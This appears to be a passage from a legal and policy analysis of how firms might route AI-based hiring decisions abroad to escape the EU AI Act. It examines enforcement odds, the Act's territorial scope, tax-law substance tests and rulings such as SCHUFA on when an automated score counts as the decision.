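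The reply to Nussbaum is that access to a large market keeps firms from moving away. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, argue that a state needs no foreign help to punish a firm on its own territory for how it uses AI. They expect the market for AI applications to have many competitors, who will object when a rival ignores the rules. Enforcing rules abroad is much harder, and in their view only a few states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can do it. They rank the EU relatively high. The Australian figures fit the market-access argument for large sellers. The argument is weaker for a contractor that sells only through a local firm, because the contractor is not known in the market and can reopen under another name.

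Evidence of firms relocating to escape rules on AI use is scarce. *Red Teaming AI Policy* reports little documentation by mid-2025 of firms getting around the AI Act by any means. Several of the older cases it collects involve a change of legal category rather than a move. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, for instance, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to obtain similar crops that the rules did not cover. A recruiter may likewise find it cheaper to describe its ranking tool as something else than to move it abroad.

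The other known cases are only loosely related:

- OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the general argument, partly because China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Either way, the dispute concerns where companies build models.
- Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching their latest models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, according to Lancieri and colleagues. A company that holds back a product doesn't escape the rule, because it has given up the use that the rule covers.
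- Google argued in court that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply because its processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. Google was defending itself against a claim, and the case does not show that it had moved the processing for that reason.

None of this involves a recruiter or lender moving abroad to escape a use-based rule. That is weak evidence that firms will stay, because a firm saves nothing by leaving before the AI Act's duties for recruitment and credit apply, and a well-run laundering arrangement would be hard to document.

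### The firm's choice in numbers

A simple model of the decision has four quantities:

- c is what the firm saves by not complying.
- k is what the offshore arrangement costs.
- F is what the firm loses if enforcement succeeds, including the penalty and lost business.
- p is the enforcement chance, the probability that enforcement succeeds from start to finish.

Going offshore pays if

c − k > p × F

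The firm suffers the loss only if someone finds the arrangement, proves that AI made the output, brings the arrangement under the rule, and collects the penalty. The chance of enforcement is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each calculated given that the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is €300,000, k is €50,000 and F is €5 million. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates of up to €400,000 for making an AI system comply with the Act, so this value of c is plausible for a firm that builds its own tool. The firm gains €250,000 by going offshore, and the break-even enforcement chance is 250,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 5%.

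| | Found | AI use proved | Brought under the rule | Penalty collected | Enforcement chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 6% | €300,000 |
| Half as likely to be found | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3% | €150,000 |
| Half as likely to pay | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3% | €150,000 |

In the base case, the expected loss of €300,000 is just enough to deter the firm, which would gain €250,000 by moving its model abroad. Halving any one of the four chances cuts the expected loss to €150,000, and the firm moves. An authority that does reasonably well at every step can therefore deter very little. In the base case, it has at least a 50% chance of success at three of the four steps, yet 94% of evaders pay nothing.

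Larger penalties help less than one might expect. The Lyon firm's maximum fine is €600,000, and the lowest maximum for a large firm is €15 million. The table below shows the chance of success an authority would need at each step, assuming the same chance at every step and c and k unchanged.

| Loss if enforcement succeeds | Break-even enforcement chance | Needed at each of the four steps |
|---|---|---|
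| €600,000 | 42% | 80% |
| €5 million | 5% | 47% |
| €15 million | 1.7% | 36% |

Making the loss 25 times larger lowers the required success rate at each step only from 80% to 36%. For the Lyon firm, the fine alone would rarely be enough. Its F would reach €5 million only if it also lost €4.4 million of business, a large loss for a firm with a turnover of €20 million.

### What the model leaves out

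The VAT record contradicts the simplest version of the model. With almost no audits of non-EU sellers and no powers abroad, the chance of enforcement must have been close to zero for many of them, and the model predicts that they would not pay. Billions of euros came in anyway. Large companies presumably value their standing with governments and customers, and their lawyers and auditors object to open breaches of the law. The model therefore probably overstates how many large firms would go offshore, but it may be about right for an unknown contractor.

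Reputation also affects a firm earlier than the model assumes. Suppose the €5 million consists of a €3 million fine and €2 million in lost clients, and that clients leave as soon as someone proves the hidden use of AI. The chance of proof is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%, so the expected loss of business is €400,000. Adding the expected fine, which is 6% of €3 million or €180,000, gives €580,000, nearly twice the base figure. But the recruiter's clients are employers, who may not care how the firm makes its shortlists as long as they are cheap. If no client would leave, the expected loss is only €180,000 and the firm goes offshore.

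The arrangement can save the firm money, since a foreign vendor may be cheaper, which is one reason so much ordinary work goes abroad. If a foreign vendor saves the firm €50,000, the gain from going offshore rises to €350,000 and the break-even chance rises from 6% in the base case to 7%.

The model also treats a continuing practice as a single decision. Some compliance costs, such as writing the technical documentation, come mostly at the start. A firm that avoids only these saves €300,000 once but risks a penalty for as long as the arrangement runs. With a 3% chance of enforcement each year, the chance of a penalty within two years is 5.9%, which is enough to deter the firm. Other costs, such as the staff who oversee the system, recur every year. A firm that avoids those can still gain overall, because its savings grow along with its risk.

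The third chance, that an authority can bring the arrangement under the rule, differs from the other three because it reflects doubt about the law, which one court ruling could settle for every firm with a similar arrangement. If the authority wins such a case, the base enforcement chance doubles to 12%, and if it loses, the chance falls to zero, however good its investigators are.

Averages can mislead too, because the same firms tend to be hard to find and hard to prove a case against. If half of the firms are careless, with a 0.7 chance of being found and a 0.8 chance of proof, and half are careful, with chances of 0.1 and 0.2, the averages are 0.4 and 0.5, as in the base case. But the careless firms face an enforcement chance of about 17% and stay, while the careful ones face 0.6% and move abroad.

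Being careful costs money, as it does in Hines and Rice's model of profit shifting. A careful firm's expected loss is only €30,000, so going offshore saves it money as long as the arrangement costs less than €270,000. A contractor that runs a downloaded model and has staff sign the shortlists could probably provide the arrangement for much less.

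## When a law applies to an output made abroad

An authority that has found a foreign arrangement and proved the use of AI must still show that the rule covers the arrangement. For the EU AI Act, this depends on paragraph 1 of *Article 2*. The first three points of that paragraph matter most to a recruiter, and each sets a different territorial condition.

| Point | Whom it covers | What has to happen in the Union |
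|---|---|---|
| (a) | Providers anywhere in the world | The provider places the system on the market or puts it into service there |
| (b) | Deployers established or located in the Union | Nothing further |
| (c) | Providers and deployers in a third country, meaning any country outside the EU | Someone uses the system's output there |

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a commentary on companies that use their own AI in-house, points out that (b) restricts where the deployer is located but not where the system was developed. The Lyon firm in arrangement A has a deployer's duties under (b) even though its servers are abroad.

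The firm's duties as a provider, such as writing the technical documentation, are less certain. They depend on (a), because (c) covers only firms outside the EU. Under (a), the firm must have put its system into service, which here means supplying it "for own use in the Union". Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union". The natural reading is that recruiters working in Lyon use the system in the Union, wherever it runs. A firm could still argue that the use takes place where the server is. If a court agreed, the firm would have only the deployer's duties.

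Point (c), the output rule, is the part of the Act that addresses output laundering. Its purpose is explained in the recitals, the paragraphs before a law's articles that set out its aims. In the example on the European Commission's *Recital 22* page, a firm in the Union contracts out work to an operator outside the Union that uses a high-risk AI system. The operator processes data from the Union and sends back the output, but the system is never placed on the EU market or used there. Lawmakers extended the Act to such operators "to prevent the circumvention of this Regulation". Arrangement B, in which a foreign vendor sells scores to the Lyon firm, matches this example almost exactly.

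The Act's definition of a provider fits the output rule badly. A firm is a provider only if it places a system on the Union market or puts it into service, which also seems to mean for use in the Union. On a literal reading, a vendor whose system has never entered the Union is not a provider, so (c) would in practice cover only deployers. Recital 22 shows that lawmakers wanted to cover such vendors, and a court would probably follow it. The definition of a deployer has no such gap, since it depends only on who uses the system under their own authority.

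### "Used" or "intended to be used"

Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies where the output "is used in the Union". Recital 22 covers foreign firms only to the extent that the output "is intended to be used in the Union". Courts use recitals to interpret an article but do not let them override its wording, so the difference could decide a case.

In *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope*, Hickman and Harper show how far the Act reaches if intent is irrelevant. A British design company uses an AI image tool to make a logo for a customer in Morocco. The customer later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. On a literal reading, the Act now applies to the design company as a deployer, although it knew nothing about the French office. A contract banning use in the EU would not prevent this, because the customer could break it.

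An intent requirement would protect the designer, but it could also help a launderer. Suppose the vendor in arrangement B sells its scores to a broker in a third country, and the broker resells them to the Lyon firm. The vendor can then say that it meant to serve only the broker.

Whether the law applies depends largely on whose intent counts and what proves it. Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, would look at the intent of whoever uses the system, because a provider generally doesn't care what happens to the output, and would also accept knowledge as enough. The broker would then protect the vendor only if the vendor really did not know where its scores went.

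The drafting history can support either side. The European Parliament proposed the intent condition as part of the binding text, and negotiators moved it to the recital. They may have meant to drop it or thought a recital was enough to preserve it.

In arrangements B, C and D, the foreign firm knows the job is in Lyon, so it has duties under both wordings. The wording matters more for companies further up the chain. Suppose the contractor in arrangement C, which sells shortlists as human work, uses a ranking tool whose maker sells only outside Europe. If intent is irrelevant, one customer's contract with a Lyon firm could give the maker all the duties of a high-risk provider. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* points out that, in practice, the maker would have to foresee this while still developing the tool. Bartylla thinks the EU's principle of proportionality should protect a maker that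 has done everything reasonable to keep its outputs out of the Union, for example by building warnings into the system.

### Outsourcing and offshoring

The word "used" is harder to apply when nobody in the Union ordered the output, so Bartylla separates two situations. In AI-outsourcing, someone in the Union receives output from a system that another firm runs abroad, as in recital 22. Under Bartylla's test, the recipient uses the output in the Union if supplying the system itself to the recipient would have counted as placing it on the EU market. Arrangement B clearly meets this test, because selling the ranking software to the Lyon firm would have placed it on the EU market.

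In AI-offshoring, the firm that wants the output runs the system itself, in a third country. One of Bartylla's examples is a foreign business that uses AI at its headquarters to evaluate applications for a job in the EU. Arrangement D, where the foreign parent chooses whom to hire in Lyon, has the same structure. For these cases Bartylla proposes a test with three parts, taken in order:

1. If the system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is. An AI system that regulates the temperature of a foreign server farm is outside the output rule, even if people in the EU depend on those servers.
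2. If another EU law already covers the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, the output is used in the Union only when the activity falls within that law's own territorial scope. Employment decisions come under EU discrimination law, credit rating under banking law, and many of the Act's other subjects under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).
3. In the few cases that remain, such as AI used in arbitration, the output is used where the affected person is.

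A simpler test would apply the law whenever the system creates a risk for someone in the Union, which would cover the rejected applicant in Lyon. Bartylla mainly objects that this would upset limits that lawmakers deliberately set in other EU laws. The GDPR reaches a foreign company that envisages offering services to people in the Union, and EU banking rules exclude relationships that only the customer initiated. Both limits leave room for cross-border business, and Bartylla finds no evidence that lawmakers meant the AI Act to remove it.

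Bartylla also relies on the history of Article 2(1)(g), which covers affected persons in the Union. The Parliament's version was expressly limited to systems that a provider had placed on the market or put into service in the Union, so it did not extend the Act to any new firms. The final wording dropped the limit, but Bartylla sees no sign that the policy changed. On this view, the applicant's presence in France is not enough to bring a foreign firm under the Act. The last objection is that firms could more easily predict whether the Act applies from existing scope rules than from the phrase "used in the Union", which covers very different activities.

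That last point is less convincing for recruitment than for banking. A hiring decision falls under both discrimination law and the GDPR, and Bartylla's post does not specify which takes precedence if their scopes differ. The test also has the same gaps as the older laws. For example, an American company with no office in Europe that recruits a remote worker in France may fall outside the GDPR, since a job is not obviously a service offered to the applicant. Under Bartylla's test, the ranking would then not count as used in the Union, although the worker lives and would work there. Recital 22 also lists "effective protection of natural persons located in the Union" as an aim, which supports the simpler test.

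### The Commission's guidelines of July 2026

The closest thing to official guidance is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026). They explain Article 50, and paragraphs 10 to 16 cover who must comply with it, including firms abroad.

The Commission's position on foreign providers falls between the article and the recital. If a provider has not placed its system on the EU market or put it into service there, "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" in the Union should not alone trigger its duties, though authorities can still treat the outputs as non-compliant. A foreign deployer has duties if it "foresees" that people will use or see the output in the Union, for instance because it posts a deepfake on a website open worldwide, but not if the content arrives through channels it could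 not foresee or control. Under this approach, the British logo designer would probably have no duties, but the vendor that knowingly sells through a broker would.

The law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *The EU AI Act* argues that providers still cannot tell what they must do to benefit. A provider might point to usage terms that forbid use in Europe, but those terms may not be enough on their own. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat a ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service as insufficient if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses.

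A firm is a deployer if it uses an AI system "under its authority". In its July guidelines, the European Commission defines authority as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is used, including its outputs. The firm does not need technical control, so it can be the deployer of a system that someone else operates. It also remains the deployer when contractors or freelancers run the system on its behalf and under its control.

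A company that commissions an advertisement from an agency is not a deployer if it does not decide or control whether and how the agency uses AI. A firm that only receives AI-generated content, without authority over the system that made it, is not a deployer either.

These guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Their explanation of authority should carry over to recruitment, because the Act has a single definition of a deployer for all its duties. Their exception for incidental use fits recruitment less well, because it is expressly about interactive and generative systems, whose output can spread online without anyone's permission. A ranking of applicants for a vacancy in Lyon doesn't spread that way, because a client has ordered it for that job.

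The advertising example is harder to apply to recruitment. A client has finished with the AI's output once it publishes the advertisement, whereas a recruiter that buys a ranking then uses it to decide who gets an interview. The Act makes deployers of high-risk systems responsible for human oversight, and the recruiter may be the only party able to correct a bad ranking before someone misses out on a job. That is a good reason to treat the recruiter as a deployer. But the Act defines a deployer by its authority over the system, and buying a list gives the recruiter no such authority.

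The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover only their classification. The Commission plans further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers of these systems and on how responsibility is divided along the supply chain.

### The four arrangements under the Act

| Arrangement | Who has duties | Ground | Where the text leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: own model on foreign servers | Lyon firm, as deployer and provider | (b) as deployer, (a) as provider | Whether a system that runs abroad is in service "in the Union" |
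| B: scores from a foreign vendor | Vendor, as deployer and, if it built the system, provider; perhaps the Lyon firm as deployer | (c) for the vendor, (b) for the Lyon firm | Whether ordering scores gives the Lyon firm authority over the system |
| C: shortlists sold as human work | Foreign firm, as deployer; probably not the Lyon firm | (c) | Whether a signed-off list is still the system's output; how much say over the method makes the client a deployer |
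| D: hiring decisions by the foreign parent | Parent, as deployer and, if it built the system, provider | (c) | Whether acting on the parent's decision in Lyon counts as using the output there |

Under B, the Lyon firm knows that it is buying AI scores and decides what to do with them. If it also tells the vendor what to score and for which jobs, it has probably made enough decisions to count as a deployer. If it buys a standard score that the vendor sells to everyone, it looks more like the bank that uses a credit agency's score.

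D is uncertain because the parent uses the ranking at its own headquarters and sends only names to Lyon. The July guidelines recognise that a deployer can exercise its authority through a corporate group, which suggests that the parent is the deployer. In a similar example, Pistillo concludes that the output rule, if it covers in-house systems at all, covers a foreign AI company that runs an in-house research system abroad and shares the results with staff who use them in the EU. Bartylla's test would probably bring D under the rule too. The parent processes the applications to staff its Lyon subsidiary, so the GDPR would apply, and under the test the ranking would then count as used in the Union.

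C is the hardest case for an authority. The contractor runs the system and knows that the shortlist is for Lyon, so it is a deployer under (c) unless its staff's sign-off makes the shortlist purely human work. It may also be a provider. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a firm can take on a provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a general system already on the market in a way that makes it high-risk. Using a general chatbot to process job applications could qualify. But all these duties fall on a firm abroad, and the client in Lyon, which an inspector could visit, may have none.

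The advertising example does not depend on what the client knows. A recruiter that suspects its contractor of using AI but leaves the matter to them has neither decided on nor controlled that use, while a recruiter whose contract allows AI only with careful human oversight has started to do both. If the example applied unchanged to recruitment, the careful client would be more likely than the indifferent one to acquire a deployer's duties.

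The Act exempts foreign authorities that share AI outputs with European police under international agreements, but according to Recital 22, the European bodies that use those outputs remain accountable for complying with EU law. The recital has no equivalent sentence for private clients.

A client may still take on duties by contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* expects European customers to pass the Act's demands on to foreign suppliers through warranties, audit clauses and requirements to report incidents. These terms help in arrangement B, where the client wants to comply, but in C a client that wants the cheap shortlist has no reason to ask for an audit.

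### How other laws reach foreign decisions

An authority has a stronger basis for acting against the Lyon firm under the GDPR than under the AI Act. The GDPR covers data processing in the context of the activities of a company's establishment in the Union, even if the processing takes place elsewhere. The Lyon firm collects the applications and decides what to do with them, so under A, B and C it has data protection duties whether or not it is a deployer. Hickman and Harper describe a narrower rule for companies without an establishment in the Union, which applies if those companies offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour.

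South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea (Article 4). The Act defines users as those who receive an AI product or service, and has a separate term for people whose rights a system significantly affects. A job applicant in Seoul rejected because of an AI ranking made abroad would belong to the second group, so the applicant's case would probably rest on the effect on the Korean market.

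Colorado and California will both start applying rules on automated decisions on 1 January 2027. Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, never took effect. The state replaced it this year with a narrower act on automated decision-making technology (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The implementing rules were still in draft in late October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The Colorado Department of Law had offered only a statement that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

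The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* protects job applicants who live in Colorado. It also protects anyone whose opportunity in Colorado is at stake in a consequential decision by a person doing business in the state. An applicant in Denver is therefore covered wherever the AI system runs. But the duties fall on developers and deployers, and the law firms Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) and Lowenstein Sandler report that these must be doing business in Colorado. A contractor abroad that sells shortlists to a single Denver recruiter could dispute that it does business there. The recruiter could dispute that it deployed anything, much as in arrangement C.

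California's rules come under the state's privacy law, which protects California residents. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they apply only to businesses that meet one of three thresholds, including annual revenue of about $28 million. A recruiter with the Lyon firm's revenue might fall below that threshold, and the rules would then apply only if it met one of the other two, which are based on personal data. The rules also exclude systems whose output a person properly reviews before deciding. Colorado has no size threshold and covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects its outcome, so its law would more easily cover a shortlist that people later reviewed.

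In the Illinois biometric case, Google argued that the state's law did not cover processing on remote servers. Illinois courts presume that a state law does not apply outside Illinois, and they look at whether the events in dispute took place "primarily and substantially" in the state. *Red Teaming AI Policy* reports that the court refused to dismiss the case, but that ruling decided only that the claim could proceed. A company would find it harder to raise a similar argument under the AI Act, because the output rule already covers systems that run abroad. Its lawyer would have to argue instead about where the output was used.

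In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged Colorado's earlier law on constitutional grounds. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), the company objected that the law applied whenever an AI system affected a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction took place. xAI argued that this regulated commerce entirely outside the state, which the US Constitution reserves to Congress. The law firm Baker Botts adds that xAI stressed it had no offices in Colorado.

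The state has since replaced the law that xAI challenged, but a company could raise the same objection to the new act's protection of residents. The objection has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court rejected a general ban on state laws that affect business elsewhere. That case concerned California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states. A hiring decision about someone in Denver is also more closely connected to Colorado than an Iowa pig farm is to California.

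## Judging an arrangement by its substance

In arrangement C, a foreign contractor's staff sign shortlists that an AI system produced, and the Lyon firm buys them as human work. If a signature is enough to make a machine's ranking count as a person's judgement, the contractor can escape the AI Act very easily. Tax authorities have dealt with this sort of paperwork for ninety years. Their main tool is substance over form, which means judging an arrangement by what it does rather than how it is written up.

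### The working tests in tax law

In 1928 an American, Evelyn Gregory, wanted to sell shares that belonged to a company she owned. If the company had transferred the shares directly to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she set up a second company, had the first transfer the shares to it, closed it six days after creating it and took the shares as its owner. The tax code exempted corporate reorganisations of this form, so she reported only a capital gain, which was taxed at a lower rate.

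In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court agreed that Evelyn Gregory had followed the wording of the tax statute and that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. It still ruled against her, because Congress had not meant "reorganisation" to cover setting up a company that existed for six days and did no business. American taxpayers normally have to prove a tax assessment wrong, so Gregory had to defend the deal.

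Congress put the economic substance doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as section 7701(o). A transaction must now meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, leaving aside federal income tax, and the taxpayer must also have had a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. A taxpayer who relies on expected profit has to show that it is substantial compared with the tax saved. A deal expected to earn $100,000 and save $10 million would presumably fail. The taxpayer still carries the burden of proof in most cases. The penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the deal, and good faith is no defence.

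European judges have given taxpayers more freedom. The British food group Cadbury Schweppes had finance subsidiaries in Dublin that paid 10% tax, and Britain taxed the parent on the profits of one of them. In *Cadbury Schweppes* (C-196/04, 2006), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that a company may set up in another member state because tax is lower there. A government can tax the parent in this way only if the subsidiary is a "wholly artificial" arrangement for escaping tax. Judges look for things an outsider can check, such as premises, staff and equipment. The government must let the parent produce evidence of real business, since the parent is best placed to provide it.

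Since 2019, member states have had to apply the general anti-avoidance rule in the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive to companies. An authority must ignore an arrangement if one of its main purposes was a tax advantage that defeats the aim of the law, and if it has no valid commercial reasons that reflect economic reality. This test is easier to meet than the "wholly artificial" test, because tax need only be one of the main purposes. The directive does not specify who has to prove what. In *Eqiom* (C-6/16, 2017), a case on an older anti-abuse rule, the CJEU held that an authority needs at least some initial evidence of abuse before it can require the taxpayer to disprove the abuse.

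The Danish beneficial-ownership cases, which the CJEU decided in February 2019, come closest to output laundering because they concern go-betweens. Danish companies paid interest and dividends, free of Danish tax, to holding companies elsewhere in the EU, which passed the money on to other owners, some outside the EU. The CJEU listed signs of abuse: the company in the middle passes on nearly everything soon after receiving it, does nothing else, and has no staff or premises of its own. The tax authority has to establish signs like these, but it does not have to identify the final owner of the income.

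| Test | What the authority has to show | What the firm has to show |
|---|---|---|
| *Gregory* and section 7701(o) | Little more than a reasoned assessment | That the deal changed its economic position and had a real purpose besides tax |
| *Cadbury Schweppes* | That the subsidiary falls under the rule on low-taxed foreign companies | That the subsidiary physically exists and does real business |
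| EU general anti-avoidance rule | Initial evidence that tax was a main purpose and the arrangement is not genuine | Valid commercial reasons |
| Danish cases | Signs that the company in the middle only passes money on | That it meets the conditions of the exemption |

The scanner group's patent affiliate, with an address and a director, would look artificial under any of these tests. If the group rents an office there and hires five people to manage patents, at a total cost of €700,000 a year, it still keeps €5.3 million of its €6 million saving. Whether the arrangement then passes depends on whether a court looks only for real activity or also compares that activity with the income. Five employees are real activity, which may be enough under *Cadbury Schweppes*, but they do little to explain €30 million of income.

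### Whether such rules reduce avoidance

Few studies isolate the effect of general anti-avoidance rules, because countries tend to adopt them together with other measures and nobody can observe the arrangements that firms never try. In the OECD paper *Tax planning by multinational firms*, Johansson, Skeie, Sorbe and colleagues (2017) found less profit shifting where anti-avoidance rules are strict, but warned that strict rules cost more for firms to follow and for governments to administer. Their measure combines several kinds of rule, so it cannot show how much a substance test adds.

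A court ruling that weakened such a rule gives better evidence. After *Cadbury Schweppes*, Germany could no longer tax parents on the passive income of European subsidiaries that did real business. Ruf and Weichenrieder (2013), in *CFC Legislation, Passive Assets and the Impact of the ECJ's Cadbury-Schweppes Decision*, found that German multinationals then held more passive assets, such as loans to other group companies, in low-tax European countries relative to low-tax countries elsewhere. Firms seem to respond to the limits courts set, and some went as far as the new limit allowed.

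The zero-tax jurisdictions provide a more direct test. Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man passed economic substance laws that applied from January 2019, after the EU threatened to blacklist them. A company in a covered business, such as financing or intellectual property, must be run from the island, do its income-earning work there, and have adequate staff, premises and spending. The laws set no minimum number of employees, and a company can hire a local service firm to do the work as long as it supervises the firm and no two clients count the same hours of the firm's work.

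These laws allow a firm to comply by adding a few staff, and service firms sell directors and office space to companies that need them. The number of companies that did this is unknown because their annual returns are confidential. The penalties gave them little reason to do more. In the Cayman Islands, the fine for a first failure is about US$12,000, rising to about US$120,000 if the failure continues, although the authorities can also have the company struck off the register and inform the tax authority at home.

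The 2019 laws had no obvious effect on the total profits shifted to havens. Gidron and colleagues found that firms based outside the United States shifted a larger share of their foreign profits to havens in 2023 than in 2018. This is weak evidence about the laws, since they did not cover several of the largest havens, such as Ireland and Luxembourg, which have low taxes instead of none. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a similar substance test for shell companies inside the EU. Its indicators included own premises, an active bank account and a qualified local director, all of which a firm could have bought in order to pass. Member states gave up on the proposal in 2025.

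The evidence suggests that substance tests probably stop the emptiest arrangements and raise the cost of the others by roughly the price of whatever the test measures. Under a rule on AI decisions, a company could hire someone to approve the AI's ranking, just as it might hire a local director to meet other substance tests.

### When a score counts as the decision

The leading European case on automated decisions is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described the method in broad terms, but withheld the weighting as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

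Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

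If SCHUFA had been right that it took no decision, neither it nor the lender would have owed the loan applicant an explanation. The lender would not have known how the score was calculated. The CJEU saw a risk that firms could get around Article 22 in this way. It held that calculating the score is itself the automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, and the CJEU accepted this as enough to meet that test.

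Unlike the tax tests, the SCHUFA test does not depend on motive. SCHUFA did not split scoring from lending to avoid Article 22, and the woman did not have to show that it had. This helps in offshore cases, because an inspector in Lyon would struggle to prove that a firm went abroad to escape a rule rather than to save money. The disadvantage is that the test also catches firms that were not trying to escape a rule.

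In arrangement B, a foreign vendor takes SCHUFA's place and the Lyon firm takes the lender's, so the ruling fits almost exactly. If the Lyon firm nearly always follows the scores, the vendor's scoring counts as the decision. In arrangement C, the recruiters who sign the shortlists work for the firm that runs the AI, so applying the ruling also requires deciding whether their review is real enough to stop the decision from being "solely" automated.

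The EU's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in April 2023, when drivers challenged Uber over closed accounts. Uber said that a team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, but the court found the review little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

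Uber had to prove its review because the GDPR requires whoever controls the data to be able to demonstrate compliance. In arrangement C, this duty helps an inspector a great deal because it applies to the Lyon firm whatever its role under the AI Act. The inspector can ask the firm how the shortlists were made, and the contractor's word that people made them is weak proof. The duty doesn't solve the problem, however, because the firm can produce a sincere statement from the contractor and the inspector still has to find a reason to doubt it.

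### The Commission's draft on human review and split systems

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend less on how well people review the output. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission says that a system is high-risk because of the purpose its provider intends, and that adding a person does not change that purpose. It treats human oversight as one of the duties that follow from high-risk status. The Commission's help page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation, with formal adoption to follow. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

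Article 6(3) of the Act does let a provider exempt a listed system that does only a minor job:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by type;
- improving work that a person has already finished;
- comparing finished human assessments with past patterns;
- preparing for an assessment, for example by looking up the relevant rules.

A contractor might try to use the second item by having its recruiters write a quick list for each vacancy and the AI improve it. Under the draft, an improvement must not change the legal or economic position of the person affected, so a tool that adds applicants to the list or removes them does not qualify. The Act also excludes any system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal characteristics such as likely performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants does this almost by definition.

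The provider must document why an exemption applies and register the system in an EU database. If an authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules, it can impose a fine.

Under the European Commission's draft, a contractor also could not avoid the rules by splitting the work among several AI tools. Suppose one tool turns CVs into tables of skills, a second compares the tables with the job advertisement, and a third sorts the results. Each tool alone might look procedural, but an authority would assess them together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The same applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A part is exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the result.

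The European Commission discounts disclaimers that a provider's own marketing contradicts. If a provider presents a tool with many purposes as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission also treats those uses as intended.

For arrangement C, the draft does not say who would be the provider of a combined system if three firms in three countries each ran one of the tools. It settles whether the tool is high-risk, but not whether a signed list is still the tool's output.

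### Influence or replacement

Some laws on automated decisions apply whenever the machine's output influences the decision, and others only when it replaces human judgement. This difference determines whether an inspector has to examine the quality of the human review.

California's rules belong to the second group. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They don't apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's new act requires only that the technology influence the decision. The table applies each law's threshold to two versions of arrangement C, assuming that the law reaches the foreign contractor.

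| Law | Threshold | Reviewers study the files and the AI ranking | Reviewers sign without reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based "solely" on automated processing | Probably not covered | Covered |
| California | Technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making | Not covered | Covered |
| Colorado | Output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Covered | Covered |
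| EU AI Act, exemption from high-risk status | System does not "materially influence" the decision | Covered | Covered |

An authority applying an influence test has proved most of its case once it shows that the AI ranked the applicants, but under a replacement test it must also find out how the reviewers abroad spent their time. A firm trying to evade the rules would prefer a replacement test, because making a cursory review look thorough is easier than hiding a ranking that shaped the result.

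In November 2025, the Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new version would let a firm rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Article 22 would still cover only "solely" automated decisions, but firms could justify those decisions more easily.

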